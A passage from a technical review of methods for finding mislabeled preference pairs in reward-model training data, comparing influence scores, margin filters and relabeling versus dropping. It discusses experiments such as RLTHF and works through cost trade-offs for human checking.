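| LiSSA, loss | 0.759 | 0.535 | 65% |
| LiSSA, lead | 0.742 | 0.587 | 78% |
| Random | 0.497 | 0.198 | 20% |

LiSSA has the higher AUROC, but TracIn has the higher average precision and is more accurate at the top of the list, where a person would start checking. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10% of images and retrained, test accuracy rose by 3.2 points using TracIn's ranking and by at most 2.2 using LiSSA's. Removing images at random lowered test accuracy.

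They compared these methods with random selection and two similarity scores that ignore the training labels, but not with training loss. The AUM experiments by Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a signal that takes little compute would have been hard to beat. The top 10% of TracIn's list contains about 3,700 of the 9,000 wrong labels, a recall of 42% at a precision of 83%. AUM had precision and recall of at least 90% on random wrong labels at high noise rates. The networks and training schedules differ between the two papers, so the comparison is rough, but AUM used no trusted images.

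Influence scores should work better when the errors are systematic. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabeling 20% of the 9s as 4s. They averaged each training image's influence over the test images the network misclassified, so the trusted set consisted entirely of the model's mistakes. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the flips and 0.4% of the clean images, or about 1,070 flips and 40 false alarms.

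The result did not hold for chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues relabeled 20% of the scans that showed fluid around the lungs as showing none, and computed influence from the last layer of a larger network. Flipped scans still tended to score higher, but many clean ones also scored high. For one misdiagnosed scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans were flips, which is more than they would expect by chance. If about half the scans originally showed the condition, about 10% of all labels were flips, and a random ten would include three or more about 7% of the time. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned the task well enough and that one layer was not enough for computing influence.

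They tested no other detector on either dataset. The digits would probably be easy for a margin filter too, because 80% of the 9s kept their correct label and the network could learn what a 9 looks like from those. The X-rays would be a better place to look for an advantage, but the influence score separated the groups only weakly there, so a simple loss ranking might do as well.

Min and colleagues tested influence against in-sample margins only, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared it with gradient similarity. None of the experiments described so far compares influence scores with the stronger low-compute signals, ensemble disagreement and loss trajectories, on the same flipped preference pairs. Adding such a test to Min and colleagues' setup would take little extra compute, since their four epochs of training already produce four margins for every pair.

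## From flagged pairs to a better reward model

A list of suspicious pairs is useful only if acting on it improves the next reward model. Good detection doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the flipped labels on the list may have done little damage, and removing or flipping the flagged labels can discard or corrupt correct ones.

### How many random flips a reward model tolerates

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped random labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. If so, even a perfect detector of random flips would do little to improve a reward model at ordinary error rates.

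Their figures are less reassuring than that. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, with the low end coming from Llama 2 7B on Anthropic-HH. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 78.9% of it ends at about 55%, which is about three quarters of the way back to guessing.

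Random flips do little damage because, at any rate below one half, they leave most labels correct for every kind of pair. The right ranking therefore still gives the lowest loss, and only the margins shrink. Shen and colleagues saw the models' predicted probabilities cluster around 0.5 as they added flips.

The flips do waste data. Im and Li find that when the two kinds of response are hard to tell apart, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with having no flips, that is 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. A small dataset may not have enough pairs to make up for this, though a large one can.

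In newer experiments, too, flipped labels harm the reward model at rates well below 30%. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels with seven grades, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some of the labels with random grades. A random grade favors the wrong response three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of all labels. RM-Bench, like RewardBench, is a public set of test pairs.

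| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

At 25%, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but lost 3.9 points on RewardBench, although the paper describes the result as matching the baseline.

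Xu and colleagues likewise report that DPO's accuracy drops quickly as flips increase, and more sharply on a cleaned version of Anthropic-HH than on UltraFeedback. They attribute this to the larger quality gap between responses in the cleaned data, which also lets a model start from a higher accuracy. A dataset that contains many errors before any labels are flipped may therefore seem less sensitive to flips because a model trained on it starts from a lower accuracy.

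Accuracy can also hide damage that appears when a developer uses the reward model. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used reward models trained on swapped labels to pick the best answer, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The improvement over random picks shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and it vanished at 50%. Yet every reward model gave its picks higher scores as the number of candidates increased, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the problem.

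### Why this tolerance does not extend to systematic flips

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and the shorter response is better in 2,500 of them. Labelers wrongly choose the longer response in 60% of those and make no other mistakes. The overall flip rate is only 15%, which a reward model could easily tolerate if the flips were random. But in those 2,500 pairs, 1,500 labels are wrong and 1,000 are right. A model flexible enough to recognize these pairs gets the lowest loss by ranking them the wrong way round. Collecting more data from the same labelers only makes it more certain to do so.

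A good detector may not be enough here. If it finds 500 of the 1,500 flips with no false alarms and the developer drops them, the remaining data still has as many wrong labels as right ones.

Im and Li suggest that their guarantee would still hold, using the average flip rate, if each pair had its own probability of being flipped. The example shows why this is too optimistic when flips depend on an attribute, because most labels in one group are wrong even though the average flip rate is 15%. Im and Li do expect the risk to rise when the flips are arranged in the worst possible way.

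Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves each altered grade one step up or down at random. A mild preference can become a tie, but no preference switches to the other response. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they altered every label. The test therefore shows that imprecise grades do little harm, but it didn't cover labels that consistently favor length or flattery. Accuracy varied by almost four points with no clear pattern, so some of the 3.9-point loss from random grades may be chance.

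In the GAPO experiments, length-based flips hurt ordinary DPO much more than random flips did. Repair can help most when flips are systematic, which is also when the reward margin is least reliable.

### Dropping, relabeling and down-weighting

Relabeling flagged pairs corrects more labels than it spoils only if over half of the pairs have flipped labels. Even then, dropping the pairs may produce a better reward model.

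For random flips, the 1 / (1 − 2ε)² rule gives a rough way to compare relabeling with dropping and down-weighting. It implies that a noisy dataset teaches about as much as a smaller, clean dataset of this size:

(right labels − wrong labels)² / number of pairs

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are flipped. The untouched dataset is worth (9,000 − 1,000)² / 10,000 = 6,400 clean pairs. A detector flags 1,000 pairs. If 400 of them are flips, dropping all 1,000 leaves 8,400 right labels and 600 wrong ones, worth 7,800² / 9,000, or about 6,800 clean pairs. Reversing them instead corrects 400 labels but makes 600 right ones wrong, which leaves 1,200 wrong labels and a dataset worth about 5,800 clean pairs.

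| What happens to the flagged pairs | 40% are flips | 70% are flips | 95% are flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Dropped | 6,800 | 7,800 | 8,800 |
| Kept at half weight | 6,700 | 7,300 | 7,700 |
| Relabeled | 5,800 | 7,700 | 9,600 |

(For half weight, each flagged label counts as a half in the top of the formula and each flagged pair as a quarter in the bottom.)

In this example, dropping the flagged pairs starts to help when about 30% of them are flips. Relabeling them is better than leaving the data alone when more than 50% are flips, but better than dropping them only when more than about 73% are. By this measure, dropping the top 100 pairs on Min and colleagues' influence list for length, 47 of which were mislabeled, would help, but relabeling them all would not.

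The formula treats all clean pairs as equally useful, which makes dropping flagged pairs look better than it is. The clean pairs that a margin filter flags are the ones the model ranks wrongly. Some are close calls, but others are hard cases that the model has yet to learn and may not be able to learn from the rest of the data.

The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of repair. In one simulation with 10% random flips, Luo and colleagues measured an error of 0.36 with ordinary training. Down-weighting pairs more than 1.25 units of spread below zero cut the error to 0.24, but moving the threshold to 0.85 units raised it to 0.41, which is worse than no repair. When the flips were clear-cut, fully reversing the worst labels gave the same error in the direction of the learned weights as down-weighting them. In that case, relabeling is useful to someone who wants a corrected dataset,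 but it doesn't produce a better reward model than down-weighting does.

### Tests of margin-based repair

Yeh and Li compared dropping flagged pairs with relabeling them on four public datasets. They trained eight reward models on each dataset, averaged each pair's margin across the models, and either removed or reversed the pairs with the lowest averages. They then trained Llama-3-8B on the resulting data with DPO and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores.

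| Dataset | No cleaning | Lowest margins dropped | Lowest margins reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 |

Dropping suspect pairs helped a little on three datasets and hurt on the fourth, UltraFeedback. These results overstate the benefit of dropping, because Yeh and Li tried shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best. On UltraFeedback, all four shares lowered the score. Reversing the labels instead never helped noticeably. The benchmark tests five ways of finding suspect pairs with both dropping and reversing, and dropping gave the higher score in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

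To find out why, they read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs where a majority of six public reward models disagreed with the label. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither response to such a prompt is likely to be good, so reversing the label doesn't solve the problem, but dropping the pair does. Some of the other flagged labels were correct, and reversing them made them wrong.

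One of their cleaning methods ignores the preference labels. It tags each prompt by topic and purpose and keeps the 6,000 with the most tags. On Anthropic-HH, the resulting model won or tied 76% of comparisons with the model trained on all the data, the highest rate of any method on that dataset. Each rate is based on 200 prompts, so small differences mean little. Still, the result shows that a better model after cleaning does not prove that the cleaning removed flipped labels.

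Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) got a better result from reversing labels in *RLTHF*. They are a different group from the one behind *When Human Preferences Flip*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for two epochs on all the human labels, then reversed every label with a negative margin. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on the original labels and on the reversed ones, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare its answers with those of the same model before DPO.

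| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, Anthropic-HH | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Negative margins reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. The gain on Anthropic-HH is too large to be sampling error, but the gain on TL;DR could easily be. Xu and colleagues conclude that reversing the labels corrected more of them than it made wrong. The win rate may also have risen because the reversed data follow one consistent ranking, which DPO can learn more easily, and because Claude's judgments often match the reward model's. Xu and colleagues did not test dropping the same pairs instead of reversing them.

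These margins were in-sample, so the model had already had two epochs to memorize flipped labels. The 25% of Anthropic-HH pairs that still had negative margins, meaning the model ranked them against their labels, may therefore have been safer to reverse than the lowest quarter of an arbitrary list. Yeh and Li reversed a fixed share of pairs, used another base model and judged the results differently. Any of these differences could explain why reversing failed for them on the same dataset.

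In Wu's experiments, reversing the 30% of Anthropic-HH pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal. This seems to conflict with RLTHF even more directly, but those pairs were probably not the ones that RLTHF would reverse. Reversing labels that contradict a competent reward model's ranking makes the data match that ranking, so a new model trained on the data should learn much the same one.

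### Pruning by influence

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested whether removing the pairs that influence scores mark as harmful improves a reward model trained on ordinary human labels. They used about 8,500 summary pairs from TL;DR, planted no flips, and dropped the posts to save computation. Without the posts, the reward model could learn what a good summary looks like but not whether it was accurate, so a correct label that favored the more accurate summary could look like a flip.

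They used their conjugate-gradient scores to remove the most harmful pairs, retrained the model from its original checkpoint, and tested it on 1,000 other pairs. Removing 10% of the data gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5 points over training on everything. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as removing nothing.

The 1.5 points are 15 test pairs. Each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about three points, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias acknowledge that the gain is not statistically significant. It is also the largest gain among several shares, and picking the largest tends to exaggerate the effect. But wrong labels in the test set make any real improvement look smaller. If 20% of the test labels are wrong at random, a true gain of 2.5 points shows up as 1.5.

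Gradient similarity was about as good as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful reduced the retrained model's accuracy to chance, while removing influence's top 30% left accuracy at about 56%. However, pairs with high helpfulness scores are not always the best training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that pairs with middling influence trained the best model.

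Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature explains the difference. They argue that helpful pairs lie where the loss is nearly flat, so the inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix and both methods work. Harmful pairs lie where the loss curves steeply, and gradient similarity doesn't account for the curvature. This explanation implies that the two rankings should agree about the most helpful pairs and disagree about the most harmful ones, but the overlap they measured, noted earlier, was the opposite. Removing either of two such similar lists of harmful pairs should also produce similar models, so the apparent advantage of influence at the harmful end may be chance.

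The formula for influence suggests a simpler reason for the pattern. When the trusted direction matches the model's own, influence is proportional to −m σ(−m), where m is the margin. A pair with a margin of −2 scores 1.76, far from the rest, while every pair with a margin between 0.8 and 2 scores between −0.24 and −0.28. The most helpful pairs have nearly equal scores, so a small difference between two methods can reorder them.

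The most important gap is the lack of a margin baseline. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared influence only with gradient similarity and random removal, although their trained reward model could have supplied every pair's margin with almost no extra computation. They cite Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who proposed filtering preference data by a trained reward model's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), and take from that work an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. If the margin filter had also gained 1.5 points, the influence calculation would have added nothing.

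### Three ways to spend the same money

Suppose a team with 100,000 pairs and an 8-billion-parameter reward model has $1,000 to improve its labels. Having a person check a pair costs $1, and an hour of GPU time costs $3. These prices are invented, but the comparison depends only on their ratio.

The team already has in-sample margins from training, so it can use its whole budget to check the 1,000 pairs with the lowest margins. Influence scores would take about 11 hours to compute, based on Min and colleagues' running time, and would also need perhaps 100 trusted labels. Computing five-way held-out margins for a model trained for one epoch would take at most four times as long as computing influence scores, if an epoch of training is no slower than a pass that computes a separate gradient for each pair.

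| Ranking | Cost before checking starts | Pairs the team can then check | Precision needed to find 400 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample margin | $0 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Held-out margin | $133 | 867 | 46% |
| Influence | $133, of which $100 is for trusted labels | 867 | 46% |

If 40% of the labels at the bottom of the margin list are wrong, either alternative breaks even by raising that share to 46%. With a budget of only $200, the same preparation would leave money for 67 checks instead of 200, so precision would have to triple to break even. The extra computation is therefore easiest to justify for a team that plans to check many pairs. Human labor then costs far more than GPU time, so precision matters more than running time when choosing between influence and held-out margins.

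RLTHF offers some evidence for spending the money on human checks of low-margin pairs, although it starts from labels made by a language model instead of flawed human ones. The procedure combines all three kinds of repair:

1. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The procedure sorts the pairs by margin and reverses the labels with the most negative margins without asking anyone.
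3. People label the next most suspicious pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the machine labels with high margins. It leaves out the doubtful pairs that nobody checked.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the new model's margins.

When GPT-4o labeled first and people labeled 6% of Anthropic-HH, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as when people labeled the same number of random pairs. On TL;DR, it was 5.3 times as large.

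But finding and correcting bad labels was not enough. In a separate test on a quarter of Anthropic-HH, Xu and colleagues started with labels from GPT-4o mini and had people label 4% of the pairs in each of five rounds. The full procedure, which also repeated the human labels and left out doubtful pairs, raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels. Presumably, the many similar mistakes left in the machine labels outnumbered the corrections. The team with $1,000 faces the same problem, since 400 corrections are only 0.4% of its data.

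The accuracies in these RLTHF experiments are probably too high. Xu and colleagues used the labels they had already reversed by margin as the "human" answers throughout, so the correct answers agreed with a reward model by construction. Such answers are easier for another reward model to learn, and they favor a procedure that chooses pairs by margin.

None of these papers compares all three approaches at the same budget. A team could run a small version of that comparison by having people check 100 pairs from the top of each list without knowing which list a pair came from. That would measure each list's precision to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to show whether relabeling is safe but not to distinguish 40% from 46%.
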